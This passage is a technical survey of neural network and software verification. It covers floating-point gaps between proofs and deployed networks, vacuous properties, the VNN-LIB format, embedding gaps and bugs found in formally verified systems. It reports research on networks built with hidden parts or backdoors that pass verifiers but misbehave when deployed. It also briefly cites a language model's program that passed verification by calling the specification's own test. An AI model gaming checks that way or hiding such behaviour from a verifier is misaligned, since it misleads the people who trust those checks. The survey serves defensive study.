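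Global robustness also does not ensure that the labels are right. A classifier that gives every image the same scores, and so labels every image a cat, satisfies all of these properties. Liu contrasts robustness around sampled pictures of pandas with robustness on all pictures of pandas, which is closer to what users want. Stating that requirement formally would again raise the problem of defining which images show a panda.

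## Deployed networks: proofs over real numbers, computation in floating point

Even with a good specification, a robustness proof for an image classifier is usually about a formula over the real numbers, while the computer running the classifier rounds after almost every operation. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, names seven verification tools that do not account for this rounding, including α,β-CROWN and Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. The tools also do not account for rounding in their own calculations, although Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN computes in 32-bit or 64-bit floating point.

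Rounding can therefore cause two different errors. If rounding affects the verifier's calculations, it may report a property as proved when it is false of the formula, which is a fault in the solver. If rounding makes the deployed network compute something slightly different from the formula, a correct proof may not apply to the device. The second error is a modelling error about the computer, and a perfect solver would not remove it, because the proof would still be about the formula rather than the computation the device performs.

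### Why the order of addition matters

A double-precision number has 64 bits and holds 53 significant binary digits. Just above 2⁵³ (about 9 quadrillion), neighbouring double-precision numbers are 2 apart, so 2⁵³ + 1 falls halfway between two of them and rounds to 2⁵³. Szász (2025), in *On the Challenges of Sound Verification of Neural Networks*, adds 2⁵³, 1 and 1 in different orders:

| Order | Double-precision result | Exact value | Interval bounds |
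|---|---|---|---|
| (2⁵³ + 1) + 1 | 2⁵³ | 2⁵³ + 2 | [2⁵³, 2⁵³ + 4] |
| (1 + 1) + 2⁵³ | 2⁵³ + 2 | 2⁵³ + 2 | [2⁵³ + 2, 2⁵³ + 2] |

In the first order, each 1 is too small to change the total. In the second, the 1s first add up to 2, which is large enough to change it. The last column uses outward rounding, which rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so the interval always contains the exact value.

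A neural network adds up long lists of numbers in every layer, and the order of addition can depend on the machine. A graphics processor, for example, splits a sum into parts and computes the parts at the same time.

### Certified networks that gave the wrong output

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, tested MIPVerify, Tjeng and colleagues' complete verifier. They darkened each test image until MIPVerify could only just prove the network robust around it, then searched the perturbation ball for an image that the running network classified differently. They tried 64 images on five implementations of the same network and found such an image in 82 of the 320 cases. The implementation using Winograd, a fast convolution method with larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82.

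CROWN, an incomplete verifier, proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original digit images but for none of the darkened ones. Its bounds were too loose to verify such borderline cases, and this looseness happened to protect it from the attack.

In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) built networks in which a rounding error inside the verifier hides a large part of the network's behaviour, so the failures were not borderline. With all three optimisation programs they tried, MIPVerify wrongly certified that the label never changed within the input region. They could also add a network of this kind to an ordinary classifier as a backdoor, so that the classifier passed verification but misbehaved when a certain pattern appeared in the input. Adding tiny random changes to the weights defeated this attack, but they suspect that other attacks are possible.

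### Theoretical and practical soundness

Careful rounding inside the verifier would prevent the second kind of failure, but it does not ensure that the proof holds on the device. Szász and colleagues call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the network's exact real-number output, even though the verifier computes in floating point. A verifier is practically sound if its bounds contain every output the deployed program can produce, whatever order of operations and precision it uses.

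They prove that theoretical soundness does not imply practical soundness, including for interval arithmetic with outward rounding. The sum above shows why. A verifier that adds the two 1s first gets an interval containing only the exact value, 2⁵³ + 2, so it is theoretically sound. A device that starts with 2⁵³ outputs 2⁵³, which is outside the interval. The verifier would prove that the output is at least 2⁵³ + 1, which would be false on that device.

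Szász and colleagues tested real verifiers on networks with a hidden part that reacts to the number format or the order of addition, so that the networks behave well under the verifier's conditions but badly in deployment. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable, and Szász concludes that no existing neural network verifier is sound for floating point.

Murray partly disagrees, and counts a few tools, such as ERAN, as sound for floating-point execution. The disagreement is presumably about what a verifier may assume. Murray's own method assumes that the device rounds each operation separately to the nearest floating-point number, so it does not cover hardware that merges operations. The constructed networks show that failures are possible when an attacker supplies the network, but do not show how often an honestly trained network fails.

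### The implementation gap

Cordeiro and colleagues call the difference between the verified network and the program that runs the "implementation gap". Verifiers usually read a network from a file in the ONNX format, which does not fix the order of operations. Neither ONNX nor the usual format for properties has formally defined semantics. The software that runs the network may use a different number type, choose a convolution method to suit the workload or merge two layers to save time. Mathematical libraries also differ in how they round functions such as the exponential.

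They cite a 2.9% difference in accuracy when researchers repeated the same training run on different platforms, and a 6% difference across a whole image-recognition pipeline. The first figure includes differences that arose during training, and the second includes camera noise and image processing, so neither measures the effect of rounding in a trained network.

One way to close the gap is to verify the program itself. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give an example of what this can catch. The function SoftSign(x) = x / (1 + |x|) is a common replacement for sigmoid (S-shaped) functions, which take more computation. Over the real numbers, it never decreases as x grows, but in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to 0.93749994 at about x = 15.000003, so a proof that the formula never decreases does not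 hold for the program.

Manino and colleagues assembled 912 verification problems in the programming language C, 450 of them safe and 462 unsafe, with networks of up to 170,000 parameters. They ran eight general-purpose software verifiers with a limit of 900 seconds per problem. On average, a tool solved 11% of the problems correctly and gave a wrong answer on 3%:

| Type of problem | Number | Average correct | Average wrong |
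|---|---|---|---|
| Single layers | 86 | 42% | 4% |
| Activation functions | 57 | 25% | 16% |
| Mathematical functions | 58 | 16% | 14% |
| Networks built for the benchmark | 380 | 6–10% | 0–4% |
| Control networks from the annual verification competition | 296 | 3% | 0% |
| Probability networks from the same competition | 35 | 0% | 0% |

CBMC, the tool that checked the lane-keeping controller's code, solved the most problems (371) but raised 121 false alarms. Another tool, PeSCo, reported 10 unsafe programs as safe, which is a more dangerous mistake. ESBMC solved 162 problems with no wrong answers. Its 2025 version solved 231 but got 10 wrong, and its 2026 version solved only 114 but got none wrong.

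Manino and colleagues estimate that repeating all their experiments would take about 3,163 hours of processor time. The largest network in the 2026 neural network competition has about 800 times as many parameters as their largest, so this approach is far from practical for most networks.

### How large the rounding error is

Rounding can make a proved property false only if it shifts the output by more than the property's margin. For a classifier, the margin is the gap between the highest score and the next. Suppose a layer multiplies n inputs xᵢ by weights wᵢ and adds the results. Leaving aside overflow and extremely small numbers, the error in the sum is at most

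nu / (1 − nu) × Σ|wᵢxᵢ|,

where u is the largest relative error of a single rounding. This holds for any order of addition. With n = 512:

| Number format | u | Σ\|wᵢxᵢ\| | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single precision (32 bits) | 2⁻²⁴ | 10 | 0.0003 |
| Single precision, with huge terms that cancel | 2⁻²⁴ | 10,000,000 | 305 |
| Half precision (16 bits) | 2⁻¹¹ | 10 | 3.3 |

If the margin is 0.1, the error in the first row is harmless, though later layers can enlarge it. The errors in the other two rows could change the label. Hardware that multiplies in half precision often adds in single precision, which makes the error much smaller than in the last row.

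Murray measured the effect on three trained classifiers, for digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs. The classifiers ran in single precision, but the formally verified program that certified their robustness calculated in exact fractions. Murray found false certificates for all three, but only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. The usual radii for these classifiers are 0.141 to 0.3 in ℓ₂ distance, at least 70,000 times larger. At those radii, a search around the certified test images found no false certificates. The search could have missed some, but rounding in single precision is a very small modelling error for networks like these. In half precision, false certificates appeared at radii of up to about 0.009, much closer to the usual radii.

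The competition networks that Manino and colleagues translated into C provide similar evidence. Verifiers that reason over real numbers had found counterexamples to 208 properties, and the C programs also violated 206 of them. This result covers only counterexamples, and proofs could carry over to the C programs at a different rate.

The results were worse when Murray altered the weights, as an attacker might. The altered networks contain large numbers that cancel exactly in real arithmetic but leave rounding errors on a computer, so a certifier that assumes real arithmetic can't distinguish these networks from unaltered ones. The digit classifier's accuracy hardly changed, from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at the usual radius. Murray found that 24 of these certificates were false, as were 204 (2.5%) of the clothing classifier's and 370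 (7.9%) of the photo classifier's.

So rounding matters most when an untrusted party supplies the network, when the device uses low precision, or when the property has almost no margin, as with SoftSign.

### Including rounding in the proof

A verifier can allow for the deployed network's rounding by requiring a larger margin. Murray's method uses a Lipschitz constant L, which bounds how fast the gap between two scores can change. The usual test certifies an image over a ball of radius ε around it if the gap is greater than Lε. Murray's test requires a gap greater than Lε + E, where E bounds the rounding error both at the image and everywhere else in the ball. Running the network in double precision as well gives a more accurate estimate of the error, and so a smaller E.

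The table shows the share of test images that were both correctly classified and certified. GPUPoly is the part of ERAN that runs on graphics processors:

| Classifier | Murray, no rounding | Murray, worst-case rounding | Murray, with measurements | GPUPoly, no rounding | GPUPoly, with rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% | 97.09% | 96.73% |
| Clothing | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% | 49.43% | 17.49% |
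| CIFAR-10 photos | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% | 41.26% | 3.00% |

Murray's adjustment to GPUPoly undercounts rounding error, so a fully sound version would lose at least as many certificates. These losses come from solver imprecision, because the bounds on the rounding errors are too loose. When the networks ran in double precision, neither tool lost any certificates.

Quantised networks avoid much of the problem by using whole numbers, which give the same sum in any order unless they overflow, but these networks need different verification methods. Engineers can also force every device to add in the same order, but *TAO* (2025) notes that this slows computation and takes engineering effort.

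### Proof certificates

If a verifier finds a counterexample, engineers can run it on the deployed network and see whether the violation is real. They can't check a proof this way, because it covers infinitely many inputs. Some verifiers therefore produce a proof certificate, a record of the proof that a much simpler program can check.

The toy network from the opening section shows what a certificate contains. On [0, 2], the network computes f(x) = x − ReLU(x − 1), and a counterexample to f(x) ≤ 1.5 would need f(x) > 1.5. The certificate splits the proof into two cases:

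- If the ReLU is inactive, then x ≤ 1 and f(x) = x, so a counterexample needs x > 1.5. Adding the two inequalities gives 1.5 < 1, which is false.
- If the ReLU is active, then f(x) = 1, so a counterexample needs 1 > 1.5, which is also false.

In larger proofs, the certificate gives the number to multiply each inequality by before adding them. The checker does this arithmetic and confirms that the cases cover every possibility, without repeating the search that found the proof.

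Verifiers make numerical mistakes, so it is useful to check their proofs. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) added certificates to Marabou and examined 113 properties that Marabou had proved. Some of the certificates were wrong, probably because of rounding, although the properties were true. The checker in that study also used floating point. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) describes a checker that uses exact arithmetic, which makes it slower, and has a formally verified core. It accepted all 90 proofs about a robot-navigation network.

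Certificates can also be very large. Their size depends on the number of case splits, which can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, according to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025). More recently, researchers have tried to shrink them, for example in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025).

A correct certificate rules out numerical mistakes in the verifier, but it doesn't extend a proof about real numbers to a network that runs in floating point. *TorchLean* (2026) narrows this gap by including models of floating-point arithmetic in the proof assistant Lean, where a computer checks every step of a proof. Users still have to trust that their device's arithmetic matches those models.

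## Checking that a property says what was meant

Exact proof checkers and models of floating-point arithmetic can make a proof match the running program more closely, but the proved statement may still be useless. A verifier checks whatever property it is given, and some properties are true for reasons unrelated to safety.

The four examples below are constructed. They use the toy network from the opening section, f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(x − 2). Suppose x is a distance in metres that ranges from 0 to 3 in practice, and any output above 1.5 is dangerous. The network is unsafe, because f(3) = 2, but a sound verifier could prove every one of these properties:

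| Mistake (constructed) | Property as written | Why it is true |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory assumptions | If x ≥ 2 and x ≤ 1, then f(x) ≤ 1.5 | No number meets both assumptions |
| Output condition that cannot fail | If 0 ≤ x ≤ 3, then f(x) ≤ 1.5 or f(x) ≥ 1 | Every number meets at least one of the two conditions |
| Wrong units | If 0 ≤ x ≤ 0.003, then f(x) ≤ 1.5 | The author wrote 3 m in kilometres, and f(x) = x for such small inputs |
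| Region the system never enters | If −3 ≤ x ≤ −1, then f(x) ≤ 1.5 | f(x) = 0 for negative inputs, but a distance is never negative |

A property is vacuous if it holds for a trivial reason. If its assumptions contradict each other or its output condition cannot fail, it holds for any network. Other vacuous properties depend on the network, but only on its behavior in conditions where it will rarely or never run.

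Such mistakes are common in hardware design, where formal verification has a longer history. Beer and colleagues at IBM reported that about 20% of formulas were trivially true in the first verification runs of a design, and that such formulas always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment model. *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (2026) recounts their finding.

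### Vacuity and mutation checks

An engineer can look for these mistakes in four steps:

1. Leave out the network and the output condition, and ask a solver for any input that meets the assumptions. If none exists, the assumptions contradict each other.
2. Count how many recorded inputs from the real system fall inside the region.
3. Leave out the network again, and ask for any output that would break the output condition. If none exists, the condition cannot fail.
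4. Change the network or the property in a way that should matter, and run the verifier again. This is a mutation check, and the changed version is a mutant.

For the toy network, suppose there are 1,000 recorded inputs spread evenly from 0 to 3, and the mutant leaves out the term −ReLU(x − 1). The last row shows the property from the opening section, for comparison:

| Property | Does any input meet the assumptions? | Recorded inputs in the region | Can the output condition fail? | Result for the mutant |
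|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory assumptions | no | 0 | yes | still proved |
| Condition that cannot fail | yes | 1,000 | no | still proved |
| Wrong units | yes | about 1 | yes | still proved |
| Region never entered | yes | 0 | yes | still proved |
| f(x) ≤ 1.5 on [0, 2] | yes | about 667 | yes | violated at x = 2 |

The recorded data also show a problem with the property in the last row, since a third of the inputs fall outside its region. None of the four steps would show that the equipment fails at 0.9, not 1.5.

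Which mistakes the engineer finds depends on the choice of mutant. If the engineer instead adds 2 to every output, the verifier finds a violation even in the region with the wrong units, so the engineer doesn't notice the mistake. Changing the output condition to f(x) ≤ −1 also fails to reveal the wrong units, but it does reveal the contradictory assumptions, because the verifier still proves the property.

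A mutant that changes nothing needs a closer look, but it is not always a fault. On [0, 2], leaving out ReLU(x − 2) has no effect because that ReLU is inactive there. *Verify the Verifier* (2026), which checks chip designs, points out that some mutants change only behaviour that the specification does not mention, so they violate no requirement. It also applies step 1 to every assertion, and counts a proof only if the tool can reach a situation where the assertion's precondition holds.

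Redundancy also complicates coverage checks. In the usual definition, a property covers a part of the system if changing that part makes the property false. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) notes that if several parts can each make a property true, changing any one of them leaves the property true, so the definition counts none of them as covered. Neural networks probably have a lot of this redundancy. Each mutant also needs another verification run, which can take hours.

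### Faulty controllers with valid safety proofs

Contradictions are fairly easy to find. Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues (2022), in *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic*, studied two subtler errors, in the same logic that Prebet and colleagues used for their highway proof. In their example, a car must stop before an obstacle. The model repeats four steps:

1. The environment places the obstacle at x_c, at least the car's braking distance ahead: x_c − x ≥ v²/(2b), where x is the car's position, v its speed and b its normal braking.
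2. An ordinary driving program requests an acceleration between −b and A.
3. A safety controller passes the request on or overrides it by braking hard.
4. The car moves for up to T seconds.

The assumption in step 1 seems fair, because no controller can avoid an obstacle that appears right in front of a moving car. The requirement is that x ≤ x_c always holds.

The faulty safety controller passes a request on whenever

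x_c − x ≥ vT + AT²/2.

This ensures that the car will not reach the obstacle before the next decision, but not that it can still stop afterwards. For example, if a stationary car is 1 m from the obstacle, with A = 2 m/s², b = 3 m/s² and T = 1 s, the right-hand side is 1 m, so the controller accepts a request to accelerate at 1.8 m/s². One second later the car has travelled 0.9 m and is moving at 1.8 m/s. It needs 0.54 m to stop but has only 0.1 m left.

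The car should now crash, but the theorem prover KeYmaera X proves the model safe. The assumption in step 1 applies again at every repetition, so the model has to move the obstacle to at least 0.54 m ahead of the car, although a real parked car would stay where it is. Selvaraj and colleagues call this kind of controller an exploiting controller, because its bad decisions force the environment to move out of the car's way.

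The proof relies on a loop invariant, a condition that holds at the start, survives every repetition and implies the requirement. Here the invariant was simply x ≤ x_c. Selvaraj and colleagues add a proof obligation: in every state that meets the invariant, the environment must be allowed to leave the obstacle where it is or move it further away. In symbols, for every state s and all obstacle positions e and e₁,

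ζ(s, e) ∧ R(e, e₁) → ⟨env⟩(e = e₁),

where ζ is the invariant, R(e, e₁) means e ≤ e₁, and ⟨env⟩(e = e₁) means that the environment can choose e₁. The state with 0.1 m left meets the invariant x ≤ x_c but fails this obligation. A stronger invariant, v² ≤ 2b(x_c − x), means that the car can still stop in time, and it meets the obligation. But the faulty controller does not preserve it, so the proof fails, as it should.

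In the other error, an assumption in the model leaves the safety controller untested. The model has the same faulty controller, but it also assumes that the driving program never requests an acceleration that would carry the car further than its current braking distance within T seconds. The car then stays behind the obstacle whatever the safety controller does. In fact, the car can never start moving, because it begins at rest, where its braking distance is zero.

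Step 1 of the vacuity checks would miss this, because the assumptions do not contradict each other and the model has valid runs. Selvaraj and colleagues instead require that the invariant can break when they remove the safety controller, which is a mutation check whose mutant has no controller. They also prove a more detailed condition that implies this one and helps locate the faulty assumption.

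The corrected controller also leaves room to stop after the next period, by adding (v + AT)²/(2b) to the distance it requires. In the example above it would need 1.67 m, so it would brake. The results were:

| Model | Loop invariant | Added obligation | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting controller | x ≤ x_c | none | yes |
| Exploiting controller | x ≤ x_c | obstacle may stay put | no |
| Exploiting controller | car can still stop | obstacle may stay put | no |
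| Unchallenged controller | x ≤ x_c | none | yes |
| Unchallenged controller | x ≤ x_c | invariant can break without the controller | no |
| Corrected controller | x ≤ x_c | none | yes |
| Corrected controller | x ≤ x_c | both | no |
| Corrected controller | car can still stop | both | yes |

Without the added obligations, all three models pass, so a successful proof does not distinguish the good controller from the bad one. The obligations cover only these two errors, and someone still has to choose R, the ways an obstacle may behave. A run-time monitor is a weaker remedy here because, as Selvaraj and colleagues note, it would detect the broken assumption only after the exploiting controller had made its unsafe decision.

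### The VNN-LIB format

Most neural network verifiers read the network from an ONNX file and the property from a VNN-LIB file. The VNN-LIB file describes what would count as a counterexample, and the verifier proves the property by showing that none exists. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that whoever writes the file therefore has to negate the property by hand.

In a constructed example, the property is that a digit classifier scores 0 higher than each of the other nine digits. A counterexample is an image for which at least one other digit scores as high as 0, so the file needs nine conditions joined by "or". If the author writes them as nine separate assertions, the format joins them with "and". The tool then searches for an image on which all nine other digits score at least as high as 0, and a proof shows only that 0 always scores higher than at least one other digit. A typing error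 that makes the assertions contradict each other also leads to a proof, because no image can satisfy them.

Mistakes in a specification are hard to spot by eye. Cordeiro and colleagues describe a robustness property that takes one line to write in mathematics but a couple of thousand in the VNN-LIB format, because the file must list every input separately.

Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, name four weaknesses of version 1.0:

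- It had no formal syntax, so different tools accepted incompatible variants.
- It could describe only one network with one input and one output. To compare two networks, people merged them into one file, which was then not the file they deployed.
- It had no number types, so a file could not specify whether a property concerned real numbers or 32-bit floating point.
- It had no formal semantics, meaning no exact rule for turning a file into a mathematical problem.

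Version 2.0, from May 2026, defines all four. A file now states its version, declares each network with the number types and shapes of its inputs and outputs, and then lists the assertions. It can refer to several networks, several uses of the same network, and hidden layers. Roy and colleagues also formalised the standard in Agda, a proof assistant, to check that it is consistent.

ONNX still lacks formal semantics, so Roy and colleagues define VNN-LIB relative to a "network theory", which lists what any network format must specify, such as its number types and the function each network computes. A property's exact meaning therefore depends on someone supplying those definitions for ONNX.

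People adopted the new version quickly. Ladner and colleagues report that every benchmark in the main track of the 2026 competition came with a 2.0 version, though tools used the 1.0 file when they did not support something in the newer one. The new types can catch a file written for a network of the wrong shape, but not metres written as kilometres, since both are ordinary numbers. The property's author also still has to describe a counterexample.

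### The embedding gap, CAISAR and Vehicle

People usually state requirements about things like distances, speeds or sentences, but a network receives numbers that other software computes from them. Cordeiro and colleagues write the whole system as u ∘ f ∘ e, where the embedding e turns a real situation into network inputs, f is the network, and u turns its outputs into an answer or action. The embedding gap is the difference between a requirement about the situation and a property of f alone.

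The aircraft collision-avoidance networks have this gap. In physical units, property φ1 requires the score for "clear of conflict" to be at most 1,500 when the intruder is distant and slow. But the networks work with normalised numbers, which their designers shifted and rescaled to a convenient range. Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025), in *The CAISAR Platform*, give the conversion for outputs:

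physical score = 373.95 × network output + 7.52.

The limit in the verifier's file should therefore be about 3.99. If an author converted the inputs but left the limit at 1,500, the property would allow physical scores of up to about 561,000, so proving it would guarantee almost nothing.

The gap between the property and what was meant is wider for text. One competition benchmark tests whether a chatbot recognises when a user is asking if it is human. Its proposers reworded each question in several ways, turned every version into a list of 30 numbers, and took the smallest box containing the results. The property is that the network recognises every point in the box as such a question. But it is hard to tell which sentences, if any, correspond to the other points in the box, or whether a differently worded question falls outside it.

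CAISAR and Vehicle are languages for writing properties at the level of the requirement. In CAISAR, the author writes φ1 in feet and feet per second and also writes down the conversion. The program adds the conversion to the network as extra operations and sends the result to any of nine verification tools. Alberti and colleagues tested this on ten collision-avoidance properties:

| Tool | Usual normalised files | Physical units, through CAISAR |
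|---|---|---|
| PyRAT | 6 proved, 4 timeouts | 2 proved, 8 timeouts |
| nnenum | 8 proved, 2 counterexamples | 6 proved, 1 counterexample, 3 crashes |
| Marabou's Python version | 6 proved, 2 counterexamples, 2 timeouts | 4 counterexamples, 6 timeouts |

All four counterexamples in the bottom right cell concern properties that other tools had proved. Alberti and colleagues suspect that differences in floating-point precision are the cause. They also found an inconsistency between Marabou and its Python version, which they reported to the developers. The more readable property was much harder for these tools to handle, so engineers have a reason to keep writing normalised files by hand, although better solver support would help.

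*Vehicle* (2024) lets users write conditions in units such as metres, and compiles the same specification for training, for verification and for theorem provers. It also checks that lists of numbers have the right length. Its link to theorem provers allows a fact about a network to become one step in a proof about a whole car. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) extends this link to the user's choice of prover. Cordeiro and colleagues note that Vehicle works with far fewer verifiers than CAISAR.

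Both languages make the embedding visible so that a reader can check it, but neither can prove that it is correct. If the installed software rescales distances with a different constant from the one in the specification, the proof will still succeed.

### Errors in benchmark properties

The verification competition's reports describe several ways a property can differ from what people meant, though the competition does not seem to keep a list of misstated properties.

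Competition organisers check a tool's counterexample by running the network on it, and rounding can make a borderline counterexample fail. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, found counterexamples that worked on one machine but not on another. They therefore scored the results twice, once exactly and once with a tolerance of one millionth. With the tolerance, the number of results counted as incorrect rose from 62 to 495. Most of these came from SobolBox, which relies on sampling and does not give sound proofs, but the total for the other tools also rose, from 7 to 58.

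Ladner and colleagues explain that a tolerance changes the property, so one tool can correctly prove the original while another finds a counterexample to the relaxed version. In 2026 they allowed no tolerance on inputs. A counterexample that needed a small tolerance on outputs still earned points, but it no longer counted against tools that had proved the property.

Other properties reflect what is convenient to test. A power-grid benchmark checks whether a network's plan keeps a grid within limits such as line capacity. Its proposers acknowledge that their changes to electricity demand do not exactly match physical laws. They also chose the size of these changes, and how far a plan may exceed the limits, according to whether a standard attack could easily find a counterexample. A proof on this benchmark is useful for comparing tools, but it is little evidence of how a network would perform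 on a real grid.

One image benchmark excludes nearly every case with a known counterexample, so a broken tool that always returned "proved" could score well on it. Two other benchmarks address this problem. One contains hidden counterexamples that ordinary searches tend to miss, and the other has 50 properties known to be true and 50 known to be false.

### Deriving properties from the network

If people cannot write a good property, they can try to extract one from the network's behaviour. Chuqin Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) did this with neuron activation patterns in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*. They found that the regions verifiers could certify around known images were too small to include test images, so they instead recorded which neurons are typically active or inactive for images of each class. The property is then that every input with the pattern for "7" gets the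 label 7.

In the toy network, for example, the first ReLU is active and the other two are inactive for recorded inputs of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The same pattern holds for every input above 0 and up to 1, a much larger region than three small intervals around the recorded points. A verifier can prove that f(x) ≤ 1 throughout this region.

*Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) observes that the original patterns included many redundant neurons and looks for the smallest pattern that still allows a proof. A pattern with fewer conditions covers a larger region. *Prophecy* (2025) takes a network, a desired output property and representative data, and learns rules about neuron activations that predict when the property holds.

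*Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) presents a method that speeds up branch and bound by skipping ahead to the point where the bounds become tight enough for a proof. On 500 problems, it cut average verification time by 17% to 30%. Despite the word "mining" in the title, the method does not write or change any properties.

The main objection to mined properties is that they describe what a network does, which may not be what it should do. If the toy network's equipment fails at 0.9, proving the mined property f(x) ≤ 1 does not prevent the failure. If a classifier has learned to recognise boats by the water around them, the mined pattern for "boat" may include pictures of empty sea. Mined properties are more useful as questions for someone who knows the task, or as a record of behaviour that should not change when engineers retrain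 the network.

### Requirements drafted by language models

Language models avoid this objection because they start from a written requirement. *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models* (2025) uses them to turn plain-language requirements into properties that a software verifier can check. *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications* (2026) splits the work into extracting requirements, discarding those that the system model cannot test, and translating the rest into formal queries. It reports that the queries were generally correct in three case studies of software-controlled machines.

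It is harder to measure whether a drafted specification is complete. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) notes that most studies only check whether a given program satisfies the specification, a test that a vacuous specification also passes. The CLEVER benchmark from 2025 requires a proof that the draft is equivalent to a reference specification, and success rates were very low. But this requirement also tests how well a model writes proofs, so a low score does not necessarily mean the drafts were wrong.

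Mutation testing takes less effort. *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (2024) replaces a program's correct output with wrong ones and checks that verification fails. One specification that people had labelled "strong" still accepted the lists [4] and [5] as outputs, because it used "if" where it needed "if and only if". It scored 0.6 for completeness.

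Agreement between two models is not enough either. In *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (2026), one model writes a specification of eligibility rules and another writes a program that should meet it. Sometimes the program called the specification's own test, so it passed verification even though the second model had not worked out the rules independently. The study removes such cases from its agreement results and uses mutants to find specifications that are too weak.

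These studies concern ordinary programs and control software, where somebody can write the requirement in words. They do not help much with a requirement such as "recognise every dog".

### Review by domain experts

People who know the system can supply conditions that a verification researcher would not think of. Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft equipment, contributed networks that estimate how long a component will last. Besides small errors in sensor readings, its properties cover how the estimate should change as readings shift in one direction and what range it should fall in for given readings.

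Even experts can write properties that are too weak. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, the engineers who designed the collision-avoidance software also wrote its properties, but networks that met one of them, φ3, still allowed collisions.

Experts can also judge counterexamples. Afzal, Gupta and Akshay (2025) point out that a counterexample for an image classifier can meet the formal definition even though a domain expert might not consider it genuine.

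A concrete counterexample is much easier to judge than a formula, but a proved property has none. Engineers can create one by loosening the property's assumptions until it fails. For the toy network, widening the region from [0, 2] to [0, 3] gives a counterexample at x = 3. They can then ask someone who knows the machine whether the distance ever reaches 3 metres.

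## Where formally verified software has failed

It is easier to judge what a proof achieves in conventional software than in a neural network, because programmers can often write down exactly what a program should do, and researchers have counted the bugs they found in several formally verified programs.

### Three distributed systems

A distributed system keeps copies of its data on several computers so that it can continue when one crashes. The computers follow a protocol to keep the copies consistent, and programmers often get the details wrong. For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three systems with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet and Verdi, which keep copies of a server in step, and Chapar, a data store.

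They read the code and specifications, and checked whether bugs known from other systems also occurred in these. They also used a fuzzer, a program that feeds software unusual inputs. Theirs duplicated and reordered network packets, interrupted writes to disk and returned unexpected errors from the operating system. They found 16 bugs:

| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not require the server to carry out a repeated request only once |
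| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool passed any program if the prover crashed |
| Shim layer, the unverified code that connects the program to the network, disk and operating system | 11 | Verdi assumed that a whole request always arrives in a single read |
| Protocols | 0 | |

Nine of the 11 shim-layer bugs made servers crash or hang. Most were errors in the environment model, in which the proofs assumed a more reliable network or disk than the real one. Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its servers sent updates by a method that can lose or duplicate packets. Verdi erased its old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost data.

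One of the 11 bugs was in a function that Verdi's tools generated from proved code. When one computer fell more than 500,000 requests behind, this function ran out of stack memory and crashed the server. The proof did not cover how much memory the function would use.

Fonseca and colleagues demonstrated the gap in IronFleet's specification by changing seven lines of the program to disable its check for repeated requests. The changed program still passed verification. The original server handled repeated requests correctly, and IronFleet's developers replied that they had never meant the specification to cover them. The other specification bug, in one of Chapar's client programs, was a vacuous check of a condition that the previous line had already established.

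The build-tool bug occurred when the prover could not start because its package mixed 64-bit and 32-bit files. The build tool read the first message, which reported no errors, and ignored the next one, which reported the crash. Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in the parts of the verifiers that do the reasoning, but they had not set out to look there.

The absence of protocol bugs among the 16 found in the verified systems is weaker evidence that the proofs helped than it may seem. In a year of bug reports from four widely used unverified systems, only 12 of 555 bugs, or about 2%, were in protocols, so we would expect none among 16 at that rate. But 390 of the 555 were in storage and management tools, and the verified prototypes had far fewer such features. Counting only bugs in communication, recovery, logging and protocols, the protocol share is 12 of 58, or 21%. If the verified systems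 had the same share, there would be about an 8% chance of finding no protocol bugs among the 11 that affected running servers. The proofs probably did help, because Fonseca and colleagues also searched specifically for protocol bugs. They warn against comparing the total bug counts directly, because the verified systems are small research prototypes.

### The CompCert compiler

The evidence is stronger for CompCert, a compiler whose central stages have been proved correct. A compiler translates source code into machine code, and a mistake in it can break a program whose source code is correct. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) describe Csmith, a tool they wrote to generate random C programs, each with only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results. If the results differed, at least one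 compiler was wrong.

In three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested produced wrong code at least once. They found such errors in each commercial compiler within a few hours. They spent about six years of processor time on CompCert, and compared where its bugs lay with those in GCC and LLVM, two widely used unverified compilers:

| Stage | GCC | LLVM | CompCert |
|---|---|---|---|
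| Front end (reads the source code) | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| Middle end (optimises the program) | 49 | 75 | 0 |
| Back end (produces machine code) | 17 | 74 | 2 |
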